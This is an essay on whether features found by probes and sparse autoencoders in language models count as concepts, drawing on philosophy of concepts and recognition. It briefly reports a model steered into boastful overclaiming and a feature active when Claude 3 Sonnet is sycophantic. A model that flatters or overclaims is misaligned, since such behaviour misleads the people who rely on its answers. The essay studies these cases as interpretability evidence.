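# Do the features that probes find in language models count as concepts? Tests of recognition across contexts

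## What a probe finds in a language model

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody writes its inner workings by hand, so interpretability researchers have to study them after training. They look for parts of the model's internal activity that respond to something a person could name, such as bridges, lies or French. One of their most widely used tools is the probe, a small classifier trained on this activity to detect whether the named thing is present in the text.

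A probe picks out a pattern in a language model, which researchers call a feature and often also a concept. Calling it a concept makes a stronger claim about the model, and that claim could be false. Someone who has the concept of a bridge can look at a photograph, read a description or hear the word in another language, and recognize the same kind of thing each time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, includes this ability in its definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information that "can be identified across different instances or contexts".

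### Activations and directions

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, 30 to 40 of them in a fairly small current model. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other part, a multi-layer perceptron, transforms the result at each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list and leave what was there in place, so that after layer ℓ the list is

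h_ℓ = h_0 + (everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added),

where h_0 is the list with which the token started. This h is the activation at that layer, and it depends on context. The token "bank" begins with the same numbers in every sentence, but, as the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, nearby words such as "mud" and "fish" let the attention layers move it towards the riverbank reading.

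Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. In the same way, the numbers in an activation h, usually thousands of them, fix a point in a space with that many dimensions. The same arithmetic works in both spaces, though nobody can picture the larger one. A second list, w, with as many numbers as h, specifies a direction in that space. The dot product w·h (multiply the matching numbers, then add up the results) measures how far h lies along w, in units that depend on the magnitude of w.

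Early researchers hoped that it would be enough to look at single neurons, which means looking at one coordinate at a time. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, though the features then interfere with each other somewhat. Barez and colleagues point out that this is still a hypothesis for large models, and that neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

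### Training a probe

To build a probe for bridges, a researcher collects texts about bridges and texts about other things, runs them through the model, and records the activations h at one layer. A fitting procedure then looks for a weight vector w and a threshold such that w·h is usually above the threshold for bridge texts and below it for the rest. The model does not change during fitting, so whatever the probe learns is stored in w and the threshold.

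The simplest procedure sets w to the difference between the two class averages. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the bridge texts averaged (3, 1) while the other texts averaged (1, 1). Then w = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The second number gets no weight because the two averages do not differ there. The natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2, 1), which is 2×2 + 0×1 = 4. A new text with the activation (2.8, 0.4) scores 2×2.8 + 0×0.4 = 5.6, which is above 4, so the probe classifies it as "bridge".

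The direction depends as much on the comparison texts as on the bridge texts. If the researcher had compared the bridge texts with tunnel texts that averaged (3, −1), w would have been (0, 2), at right angles to the original w. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Stories to Features* that a concept label alone does not fix a direction, so they define each direction by a pair of opposites. They chose 1,036 pairs, such as hardiness and helplessness, had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, and subtracted one side's average activation from the other's.

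The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three bridge texts score 5.6, 4.5 and 3.0, and three other texts score 3.5, 2.0 and 1.0, the bridge text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives the equivalent textbook definition, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

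This number is calculated without a threshold, so it can stay at 1 in a new setting where every score has dropped by three points and the old threshold would reject every text about a bridge. It also depends on which negative examples are used. Almost anything will separate bridge texts from random web pages, but texts about rivers and ferries that never mention a bridge are a harder test. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, supplies both kinds of negatives. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes the hard ones as texts on a related topic that specifically avoid the concept.

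A probe can also reach a high AUROC before w is estimated precisely. With only 8 stories per side, Scherbakov and colleagues got median AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.93 on new stories, depending on the model. But when they built each vector twice, from separate sets of 8 stories, the two versions had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction), which puts them more than 60 degrees apart. With 128 stories per side the cosine rose above 0.9, and two halves of the full set gave almost identical vectors. The difference between the small-sample vectors therefore looks like sampling noise around one direction, at least within this collection of stories, rather than a sign of rival directions in the model.

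 Still, a probe can evidently sort texts well while much of its w is noise.

### Features without labels

A probe finds only what someone thought to label. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, does without labels. It is a second network that translates an activation h into a much longer list z and then tries to rebuild h from z. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

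where D(z) is the rebuilt activation. The first term penalises bad copies. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. If training goes well, the SAE describes each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large stock, and each direction in the stock is a candidate feature.

To name a feature they have found, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person, or more often another language model, what these texts have in common. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) survey this practice in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* and report a discouraging early result for single neurons, which researchers label in the same way. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 received a description from which a second model could predict the neuron's activity with a correlation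 of at least 0.8.

Labels seem to help when the property is known in advance. In *AxBench*'s detection test, differences of means and trained linear probes were among the best methods, and plain SAEs did significantly worse.

### Changing the activation

A probe can detect information that the rest of the model never uses. Steering helps rule this out. The researcher adds a multiple of w to the activation while the model is running and observes how the output changes. In the two-number example, adding w = (2, 0) to the average activation for texts about something else moves it from (1, 1) to (3, 1), the average for bridge texts. If the model then starts writing about bridges, later layers must be sensitive to that direction.

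Scherbakov and colleagues steered three models along nearly all their vectors. In one example, a user asked a model to argue that it was better than its competitors. When steered along the vector from intellectual honesty to overclaiming, the model wrote that it was "the ultimate genius" and had won the most prestigious awards. Another language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on expression of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the researchers combined the grades into one score. At the best settings, the average scores were between 1.18 and 1.27, so steering had a real effect but fell short of full control.

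Successful steering also does not show that the direction is the only one involved. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. A single direction can push a model towards or away from refusing a request, but the model may still represent refusal in other, undiscovered ways in other layers.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which is the claim that a model represents a property as a direction in activation space. Under this hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with that direction measures how strongly the property is present, and adding the direction to an activation shifts the output accordingly.

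In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith separates two claims about how many of a network's features are directions. Smith is an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind but was writing for himself. The weak version says that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and Smith thinks the evidence for this is good. The strong version says that all or nearly all of them are. People often also assume that each direction stands for one thing a human can understand in isolation. Together, the strong version and this assumption imply that a long enough catalogue of features would describe everything the model computes, which Smith disputes.

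Part of Smith's complaint is that finding many examples of one kind of thing does not show that there is nothing else, and he gives reasons to expect something else. A program that repeats a step keeps a counter, which does a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a variable, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to say what it was. A system may also have knowledge that isn't written down anywhere inside it. Borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith suggests that a network could play legal knight moves using a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no internal item that stands for the rule. He also doubts that the world is divided into simple concepts, and asks whether "dog" is simple or a compound of greyhounds and all the other breeds.

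Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, reports circular features that models use for sums that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Moving an activation along the circle changed the model's answer in the predicted way.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a model stores features as directions from the stronger claim that a linear readout can recover them. Researchers often conflate the two, but interference from all the other features can spoil the readout even when the model stores the feature. A linear probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature.

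Smith's argument undermines the step from a catalogue of features to a full account of the model, but it does little to discredit a probe that succeeds. A probe for bridges needs bridges to be linearly readable in the activations it is applied to, and the weak version allows many such cases.

### From "feature" to "concept"

The word "feature" makes it easy to claim more than this. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. A researcher who has found a direction that responds to texts about bridges can say that the model "has a bridge feature", which suggests that the direction's content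 has been established too.

Researchers use "concept" in several ways. Barez and colleagues use "feature" for any representation in a model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, so every feature corresponds to a concept by definition. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a human-understandable description of a pattern that the model has learned. According to *Retrieval is Enough*, one set of test items in *AxBench* defines each "concept" by the label that an automatic procedure gave to an SAE feature. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a labelling prompt that requires the answer to begin "The shared latent concept is", although the labeller may reply that there is no coherent concept. In practice, then, calling a direction a concept can mean little more than that somebody managed to summarise the texts on which it is active.

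Beckmann and Queloz argue for the stronger reading, that a feature does for a model what a concept does for a person, by connecting the many ways in which one thing can turn up. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) is more sceptical, and objects that SAE research often takes the link between features and human concepts for granted. Much depends on what a concept is, which philosophers dispute, but a small example shows why a good probe cannot settle the question by itself.

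If activations again consist of two numbers, English texts about bridges might average (3, 1), French texts about bridges (1, 3), and all other texts (1, 1). The model then has one pattern for bridges in English and another for bridges in French. In an even mixture of the two languages, bridge texts average (2, 2), so a probe trained on that mixture has w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 3, the score of the halfway point (1.5, 1.5). A typical bridge text scores 4 in either language, and a typical other text scores 2. As long as individual texts stay close to their averages, the probe makes no mistakes and its AUROC is 1.

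The model had separate numbers for English and French, and the probe added them together. The AUROC would have been just as high if the model had used a single representation for both languages. A high AUROC alone therefore shows that some w covers all the cases, but not that the model has one representation that it applies wherever what the probe detects appears.

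## What a feature would need to be a concept

A direction might respond to bridges in English, in French and in photographs and still not be a concept. English speakers sort speech sounds into /r/ and /l/ across voices and accents, and they hear a sharp boundary between the two, but most have never thought about the sound /r/. Their hearing relies on a category that plays no part in their thinking, so many philosophers would not call it a concept. These philosophers would add different requirements depending on what they think a concept is.

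### Three uses of the word

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Concepts*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) call concepts "the building blocks of thoughts" and regard this description as relatively uncontroversial. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing concepts are.

Cognitive scientists usually take a concept to be a mental representation, something like a word in the head. The thought that bridges rust contains one representation of bridges and another of rusting, and either can also be part of other thoughts.

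Psychologists who study how people categorise things often use "concept" to mean a body of information. The philosopher Edouard Machery defines a concept in this sense as the knowledge about something that a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default when making judgements about it. He argues that at least three different things fit this definition. A prototype of a bridge records what bridges are typically like, exemplars are memories of particular bridges, and a theory covers causes and purposes, such as what holds a bridge up. Because these differ in their contents and in the mental processes that use them, Machery concludes that psychology should drop the notion of a concept and study prototypes, exemplars and theories instead. Some critics doubt that people retrieve a fixed set of information by default, since someone planning to hunt birds recalls different things from someone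 choosing a pet bird. Others use "concept" for the representation that gives access to all this information.

In a third use of the word, having a concept means having an ability or a set of abilities, such as telling bridges from other things, drawing conclusions about them, and understanding what other people mean by "bridge".

A direction in a model's activations could be a concept only in the sense of a representation, because the abilities belong to the whole model. The numbers that make up a direction for bridges don't contain the information that bridges cross rivers. If the model has that information, it is in the weights that connect this direction to others. Beckmann and Queloz seem to accept this when they write that a feature becomes evident in activations but that the weights encode it, by disposing parts of the model to respond to certain inputs. So most tests of concept possession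 apply to a direction together with the model around it.

A difference-of-means probe resembles a prototype because it averages over many instances and scores a new case with a linear measure, which is roughly how Machery describes prototype models. But the researcher computes the average, so the resemblance is a fact about the probe, and the model itself may store nothing like a prototype.

### Free recombination

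Concepts should combine in new ways. The philosopher Gareth Evans made this a condition on thought, which he called the generality constraint. It holds that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the bridge is closed and that the tunnel is flooded can also think that the bridge is flooded, even with no reason to believe it.

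Adding directions together is not enough to meet this condition. If a model represented a scene by summing one direction for each thing and each property in it, a red bridge beside a green boat would come out as

v_red + v_bridge + v_green + v_boat,

and so would a green bridge beside a red boat. A bare list of active SAE features has the same defect. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example with more at stake: features for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model was representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

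Language models do keep such combinations apart, at least sometimes, and researchers have some idea how. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that on certain tasks a model adds the same abstract tag to a thing and to its attributes. In a story where Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Peru, the activations would contain roughly

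v_Greg + t₁, v_Italy + t₁, v_Maria + t₂, v_Peru + t₂,

with the tags t₁ and t₂ in a region of activation space that serves this purpose. Feng and colleagues later built a probe on this finding. One part of it finds names, another finds countries, and a third matches them by their tags, so that the output is a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The tag has nothing to do with Greg or Italy in particular, so the same mechanism could in principle pair any name with any country, which is the sort of freedom Evans had in mind. The experiments covered small artificial worlds, though, and Chalmers calls the method highly regimented.

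Behavioural tests support the same conclusion. Researchers train a transformer on artificial data that omits certain combinations, then test it on those combinations. According to Millière and Buckner, standard transformers are almost perfect at using known words in new places within familiar structures, but fail almost completely when the structure itself is new, as with prepositional phrases nested more deeply than any in training. Later work attributes part of this failure to quirks of the benchmark's notation. The generality constraint is mostly about known parts in known structures, so the transformers' success with familiar structures is the relevant result.

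An attempt to edit what a model "knows" gave a less encouraging result. Researchers altered GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, but Chalmers points out that the prompt "Rome has a tower called" did not bring up the Eiffel Tower. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would manage both. The failure may reflect the editing method more than the knowledge that the model acquired in training, so I treat it as only weak evidence of what features can do.

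Philosophers also disagree about how much recombination to demand. On a strict reading of the constraint, anyone who has the concepts of a bridge and of a prime number must be able to think that a bridge is prime. Weaker versions require only combinations within a reasonable range. Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, argues that several versions are badly motivated and that invertebrates pass the well-motivated ones. He still insists that a creature with concepts must be capable of thinking, and uses a digger wasp to show why this requirement matters. The wasp builds a tower over her nest and stops when it is three of her own body lengths high. It would be odd to credit her with the concept of three body lengths on that basis alone.

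Carruthers's defence weakens the recombination requirement, but a model must still meet the other requirement. The tagging experiments suggest that some features could pass a weak version of the constraint. A probe's AUROC is no evidence of whether a feature passes, because a good bridge probe should give "the bridge is closed" and "the bridge is open" the same high score.

### Inferences that come with a concept

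Christopher Peacocke holds that a correct account of what it takes to grasp a concept determines what that concept is. His standard example, which Jerry Fodor quotes in his review of Peacocke, *Unpacking a dog* (London Review of Books), is conjunction. To have the concept "and", a thinker must find certain inferences "primitively compelling" because of their form. Presumably these include the step from "the bridge is old and the bridge is closed" to "the bridge is closed", which the thinker accepts without working it out from anything more basic. According to a review of Peacocke's later book *Truly Understood* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the underlying idea is that concepts must reflect rational relations between thoughts.

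A direction cannot make an inference, but a researcher can check whether a model moves from one sentence to another because of their form. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models can develop a circuit for syllogisms that works the same way whatever the syllogism is about. Knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override this circuit when the logical conclusion conflicts with the facts. People are also more willing to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, so a standard that disqualified a model for such lapses would disqualify most people too.

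The term "compelling" is harder to apply to a model. A researcher can measure how probable the model makes the right continuation, but the dispute is about whether a high probability amounts to finding an inference compelling.

It is also unclear which inferences someone must make to have the concept of a bridge. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) describes how a model's computation was traced as it processed a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The question activated features for capitals and states, then one for Texas, and so raised the probability of "Austin". This looks like an inference from feature to feature. But a person can have the concept of Dallas without knowing which state it is in, so on Peacocke's view this step shouldn't count towards possessing the concept. His account must distinguish the inferences that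 make up a concept from those that rest on factual beliefs. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) objects that this distinction is dubious and that the account is circular, and questions whether primitively compelling transitions are psychologically real.

If the objection to the line is right, nobody can list the inferences that a bridge feature has to support. The standard would still be usable for "and", where the inferences are few and everyone agrees on them, but most features that researchers call concepts are more like "bridge".

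### Getting it wrong

A person who has the concept of a bridge can misapply it, for example by mistaking a pier for a bridge in fog. If a feature's content were whatever activates it, the feature could never be wrong. Millière and Buckner give the philosophers' usual example of a frog with a neural state that flies normally cause but bees sometimes do too. On a simple causal theory, the state means "fly or bee", so the frog is right even when it snaps at a bee.

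The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises the same problem, since Chalmers notes that other bridges can also activate it. These activations might be errors, or the feature might represent something broader than one bridge. Beckmann and Queloz suggest a third reading, in which the strength of a feature reflects how strongly the input points to the thing it represents. Weak activation by another bridge would then be more like a faint suspicion than a false judgement. But someone has to decide how much activation counts as applying the concept, and with a probe, the researcher sets that threshold.

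Many philosophers solve the frog's problem by appealing to function. The frog has the state because the state helped earlier frogs catch flies, so its function is to detect flies, and it malfunctions when a bee triggers it. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière extend this account to language models. They argue that training, which changes a model's internal states according to how well those states serve its outputs, is the right kind of selection history.

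Whether the argument applies depends on the stage of training. Beckmann and Queloz apply it to language model training in general. Millière and Buckner, one of whom helped to devise it, are more cautious. They say that next-token prediction seems to select only for getting text right, so it is doubtful that this alone could give a state the function of tracking real bridges. They think the missing selection comes from later training, particularly fine-tuning on people's preferences, which rewards outputs for qualities such as factual accuracy. If so, a feature in a model that has only learned to predict text might have no function beyond the text. For a feature in a finished chatbot, we would still want evidence that the later training selected this particular direction, and did so because of its connection with bridges.

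Beckmann and Queloz mention a less demanding view, on which someone has a concept if other people can assess whether that person applies it correctly. Language models plausibly meet that condition, but it does little to single out any one feature.

Researchers who have a theory of what a state is supposed to represent can at least test whether an error comes from that state. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. Suppose a sentence has a singular subject and the model wrongly predicts a plural verb. The researcher checks whether a probe classifies the activation as plural, then shifts the activation so that the probe classifies it as singular, without changing anything else. If the model now predicts a singular verb, that is some evidence that it had misrepresented the subject. One could look for a similar case with bridges, such as a story about a pier that the model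 continues as though people could use it to cross to the other side.

The probe's mistakes are easier to identify than the model's, because the researcher gave the probe a function when building it to detect bridges. The probe can give a false alarm even when the model has made no mistake.

### Beckmann and Queloz's argument

Beckmann and Queloz do not need features to pass all of these tests. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

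1. Human concepts bring diverse manifestations of a thing or property under a single representation.
2. Some features in language models do this too, and they drive the model's output.
3. So these features are functionally analogous to human concepts.

The first premise is hard to fault as a claim about one function of concepts, which Ruth Millikan calls same-tracking, but it doesn't define what a concept is. Babylonian astronomers had one concept of Venus as it appears in the morning and another of Venus as it appears in the evening, and did not realise that these were the same planet. Neither concept brought all the appearances of Venus together. The perception of /r/ does bring many sounds together, but it isn't a concept, at least for those who require concepts to figure in thought. Beckmann and Queloz treat the linking of features into facts as a further, higher kind of understanding,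 so their argument about concepts is almost entirely about unification.

Their main evidence for the second premise is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic found with an SAE in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to different descriptions of the bridge, in several languages, and to pictures of it. Its strongest activations occur only when the bridge is present, which is evidence against its being a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge.

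Steering this strong is weaker evidence about what the direction does at its usual strength. Grindrod remarks that steering is somewhat artificial, since visible results tend to need activations the feature would not normally reach. He adds that it often makes the model produce nonsense. He still accepts that where steering works, it suggests the feature has a causal role, which seems fair.

The claim that features unify manifestations faces a more specific difficulty, because training rewards an SAE for activating few features at once. Suppose an SAE had one feature for women's names and another for the name "Lily". Both would be active on every "Lily", and both would add to the sparsity penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by keeping the general feature inactive on "Lily", so that it covers only the other women's names. Researchers call this feature absorption. The label "women's names"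 would still fit most of the examples that a labeller saw, but the feature would miss one of the manifestations it appears to unite.

Sparsity can also merge concepts that people keep separate. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and each is active at strength 1 on a text about a blue square. Together they add 2λ to the training penalty. A single direction of length 1 for "blue square" can rebuild the same activation at strength √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore pushes an SAE with room for more features to learn "blue square", "red square" and "blue circle" as separate features, even if the model represents colour and shape independently.

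Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge problems of this sort in a note and point to proposed solutions. Their premise is only about "some features", so a few well-studied cases would be enough to support it. Extending the conclusion to the millions of other features from the same SAE would take much more evidence.

The conclusion that features are functionally analogous to concepts is modest. A camera's aperture is functionally analogous to an eye's pupil because both control how much light gets in, but this doesn't imply that cameras see. Similarly, a feature could perform one function of a concept in a system that lacks the others. Elsewhere, Beckmann and Queloz make the stronger claim that models can develop structures that warrant talk of understanding "in a non-metaphorical, mechanistically grounded sense". That claim also depends on their view that understanding is fundamentally a matter of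 grasping connections, and on counting what a feature does as grasping a connection. They add that models differ from people in running many different mechanisms in parallel.

### Features that may not be concepts

Chalmers accepts that many features may correspond to concepts, such as those for Rwanda and the Golden Gate Bridge, but holds that not all of them clearly do. His main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic. A person can flatter people without thinking about sycophancy or even having the concept, so the feature might reflect a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents. Another feature seems to mark code as unsafe, which is closer to a proposition than to a concept. There could also be features for attitudes such as uncertainty.

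The same set of features is also patchy. Chalmers notes that just under half of them seemed interpretable, with Claude doing the interpreting, and that only a little over half of the 32 London boroughs had their own feature. A larger SAE might fill some of these gaps. This doesn't contradict Beckmann and Queloz, who expect some features to have no human counterpart.

Grindrod cites Chalmers for the stronger claim that many features are not units of meaning in the philosopher's sense. Grindrod himself argues against the idea that word meanings are built from features, so that "king" would be a sum of features such as masculine, royal and leader. An SAE does rebuild the activation for "king" by adding features together, but he argues that this doesn't show that the features are parts of the word's meaning. He imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet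 into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and one could rebuild many words from a common stock, but one would learn nothing from the strips about what the words mean.

Grindrod then looks at individual features. In the opening of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim about the mouth", one SAE of a very small model represents "growing" mainly with four features, which respond respectively to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "I", and verbs about the body. The feature for forms of "grow" is by far the most active relative to its maximum and alone seems to carry most of the meaning. A random sample from a larger model includes features for air conditioning systems and for the phrase "working on", which are not plausible components of other meanings. Grindrod admits that he hand-picked "growing", but he chose it because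 it was unusually tidy.

Grindrod's alternative is holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the other words. In a language model, these would be relations of nearness, with "king" close to "queen" and "prince". Features can join the same network as further nodes if they can be counted. It isn't obvious that they can, since there is always another direction between any two. Grindrod answers that nobody should expect a meaningful feature halfway between the one for salt and the one for air conditioning. This answer appeals to intuition and doesn't yet provide a way to count features in practice. He also presents holism as the picture of meaning that language models suggest, without claiming that it is true of human language.

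If holism is true, a feature labelled "bridges" gets much of its content from the other features and words near it, which the label leaves out. The feature could still be a concept, since a human concept of a bridge may well depend on neighbouring concepts in the same way.

Shani (2026) takes the most skeptical view in *From Found to Designed*, a position paper from July with no new experiments. The paper asserts that the features researchers have recovered "fall far short of human concepts", which it describes as structured, hierarchical, compositional, and stable across encounters and individuals. Shani argues that nothing in the design of a language model requires its features to combine systematically, and that only a fraction of SAE features recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. Shani proposes building explicit concepts into models instead of looking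 for them afterwards.

Neither argument quite establishes the conclusion. A model might learn to combine features even if its design doesn't force it to, and the tagging experiments suggest that some models have done so in a limited way. In the random-start comparisons, researchers retrain the SAE but not the language model. If two SAEs find different features in the same model, the boundaries of at least some of those features depend on the SAE. That is a good reason to distrust a catalogue of features, but a weak reason to think that the model has no stable representation of bridges. Rerunning an SAE also doesn't test Shani's requirement of stability across encounters. To test that, a researcher has to keep the model and the direction fixed and vary how the bridge appears.

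## How a thinker recognises something again

People can recognise a friend from behind, on the phone or in a blurred photograph, and they can recognise that an unfamiliar animal is a dog. The word "recognise" covers different abilities, which the philosopher Greyson Abid separates in *Recognition and the perception–cognition divide* (2022).

### Kinds and individuals

Abid uses "type-recognition" to mean placing a thing in a familiar kind by its appearance. The kinds are usually moderately general, such as dog or car, rather than greyhound or vehicle. Abid can type-recognise his cousin's new dog the first time he sees it, because he has seen plenty of other dogs.

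Token-recognition means registering a thing as the same individual observed before. The earlier observation can be indirect, so someone who has only seen Hugh Grant in films can token-recognise him in the street. Abid tentatively holds that token-recognition can happen without type-recognition. Suppose someone sees a brownish, medium-sized creature running through the trees at dusk. They can't tell that it is a dog, but they are sure that it is the same creature that ran there the day before. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge would be a candidate for token-recognition, while a feature for bridges in general would be a candidate for type-recognition.

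Neither term covers keeping track of a cyclist who passes behind a truck and comes out on the other side. People can track an object through a gap like this, but they do much worse if it reappears too far away or slightly late. Visual working memory lasts a little longer, but it fades within about ten seconds. Token-recognition has no such narrow limits. Abid cites an experiment by Larzabal and colleagues in which people recognised, at a rate above chance, pictures they had last seen 8 to 14 years earlier.

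Someone can also recognise a person without remembering any earlier meeting. In his dissertation, *Recognition is an Interface Between Perception and Cognition* (2023), Abid uses the psychologist George Mandler's example of a man on a bus who is sure he has seen another passenger before, but has no idea who it is. The man remembers that it was his butcher only after the passenger gets off. Most psychologists now think that familiarity and recollection depend on separate processes, and that either is enough for recognition. Recognition doesn't require a judgement either. Bertrand Russell's example was a horse that recognises its stable when it returns, presumably without judging that it has been there before.

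### Perception and memory

Abid argues that token-recognition is a hybrid of perception and cognition. (From here on, "recognition" means token-recognition unless the context is about kinds.) His test for the perceptual half is that a person's response to a thing is at least partly perceptual if it varies with their viewpoint on the thing. For example, a tree takes up more of the visual field from 50 feet than from 100. My belief about where my bicycle is may also change when I step outside, but only because I get new evidence there, and a phone call from a neighbour could change it too.

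Several memory experiments suggest that recognition passes this test. Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each and then asked them to pick the old picture from a pair. They were right 93% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, 88% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. The last figure is hard to interpret because some of those changes, such as opening a dresser drawer, altered the object and not the viewpoint. Hollingworth and Henderson avoided this problem by rotating one object in a scene by 90 degrees, and people picked the original well over 80% of the time. But rotation also brings different surfaces into view. Standing and colleagues used mirror images, which show the same surfaces, and found similar accuracy after half an hour.

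These results show that people remember the view from which they saw something, but it is less clear that recognising the thing depends on that view. Someone who notices that a picture of a hammer has been flipped has still recognised the hammer. Abid acknowledges that the evidence on whether a new viewpoint hinders recognition is mixed, and cites work suggesting that people store both kinds of information and use whichever suits the task.

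His argument for the cognitive half draws on a model of face recognition that Bruce and Young published in 1986. In this model, the visual system turns a face into a code that leaves out passing details such as hairstyle. Each familiar face has its own recognition unit, which stores codes from earlier encounters and becomes more active the more closely a new code resembles them. Each unit connects to a node for that person, which their voice can also activate and which leads to memories about them.

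The stored codes for faces persist when no face is visible, and part of their function is to represent absent faces. On a common view, perceptual representations depend on something that is present. Abid concludes that the stored codes are cognitive, and that recognition is partly cognitive because it requires them. The argument fails if perception has lasting representations of its own. The visual system seems to assume that light comes from above, and it may store that assumption as a representation, but Abid is inclined to think that it only behaves as if it made the assumption.

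### Capgras syndrome

People with Capgras syndrome believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. *The Unbearable Likeness of Being* describes a patient called Arthur who, after a head injury, keeps insisting, "That man looks identical to my father but he really isn't my father."

Abid uses Capgras syndrome to show what people would lose without token-recognition. A patient may know that she has a partner and see that the man next to her looks exactly like him, yet not recognise that he is her partner. She doesn't connect the face she sees with what she knows about him.

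The usual explanation is that the patient no longer responds emotionally to familiar faces. A healthy person's skin conducts electricity slightly better when they see a familiar face. In patients with the visual form of the syndrome, this response is almost the same for familiar and unfamiliar faces, but it still differs between familiar and unfamiliar tones. Patients with a rare auditory form respond normally to faces but not to voices.

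It is unclear whether there is anyone these patients fail to recognise. Many of them do moderately well on a test in which they see two faces and choose the one that appeared earlier. If emotion is merely a cause or an effect of recognition, a patient may recognise his father and make his mistake afterwards. If a feeling is part of recognition, he doesn't recognise his father, and a phone doesn't recognise its owner when her face unlocks it. Abid thinks that supporters of either view could account for any likely evidence, and he leaves the question open. That uncertainty weakens his use of the syndrome as an example of lost token-recognition. But the patients show that a person can match faces fairly well, and see a perfect likeness, without accepting that the person in front of them is the one they know.

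### Knowing which thing one is thinking of

Recognition matters to the theory of concepts because of a principle Russell proposed in 1912: nobody can make a judgement about something without knowing what the judgement is about. Gareth Evans looked for a reading that would make the principle true. As Millikan explains in *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of*, he took it to require that a thinker can distinguish the object of a thought from all other things.

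Someone can think about a particular thing by knowing a description that fits only that thing. Evans thought recognition offered a more basic way, which he called recognition-based identification. A person who would know Alice on sight can think about Alice in particular, even if every description they could give of her also fits other people.

Evans's example of a thinker who fails the requirement is a man who saw two identical steel balls on different occasions. After a blow to the head, he forgets one of them. He remembers the other, but not when or where he saw it, and he couldn't tell the two apart. Although only one ball caused his memory, Evans denies that the man can think about that ball, because nothing the man can do would show that his thought concerns it and not the other.

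Millikan believes that Evans is subtly wrong about this case. Suppose a philosopher set it up as an experiment. Years later she finds the man, takes the ball out of her pocket and explains what happened. He can now connect his memory with the ball in front of him, so the connection was never impossible. Evans had stipulated that the man does not think of the ball as the one that caused his memory, but Millikan replies that any normal adult would understand the phrase "the ball you remember".

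Evans also denied that a person recognises something by comparing a present impression with a stored one. Wittgenstein had already objected that recognising something doesn't feel like making a comparison. Evans added that people find things familiar even when they can't call up any earlier impression, as happens to the man on the bus. He accepted that the nervous system might store information about a face, and that a programmer would have a computer measure the ratios of distances between facial landmarks. But the person can't use this information and would be surprised to hear about it. So Bruce and Young could be right about how stored codes work even though nobody recognises a friend by consulting them.

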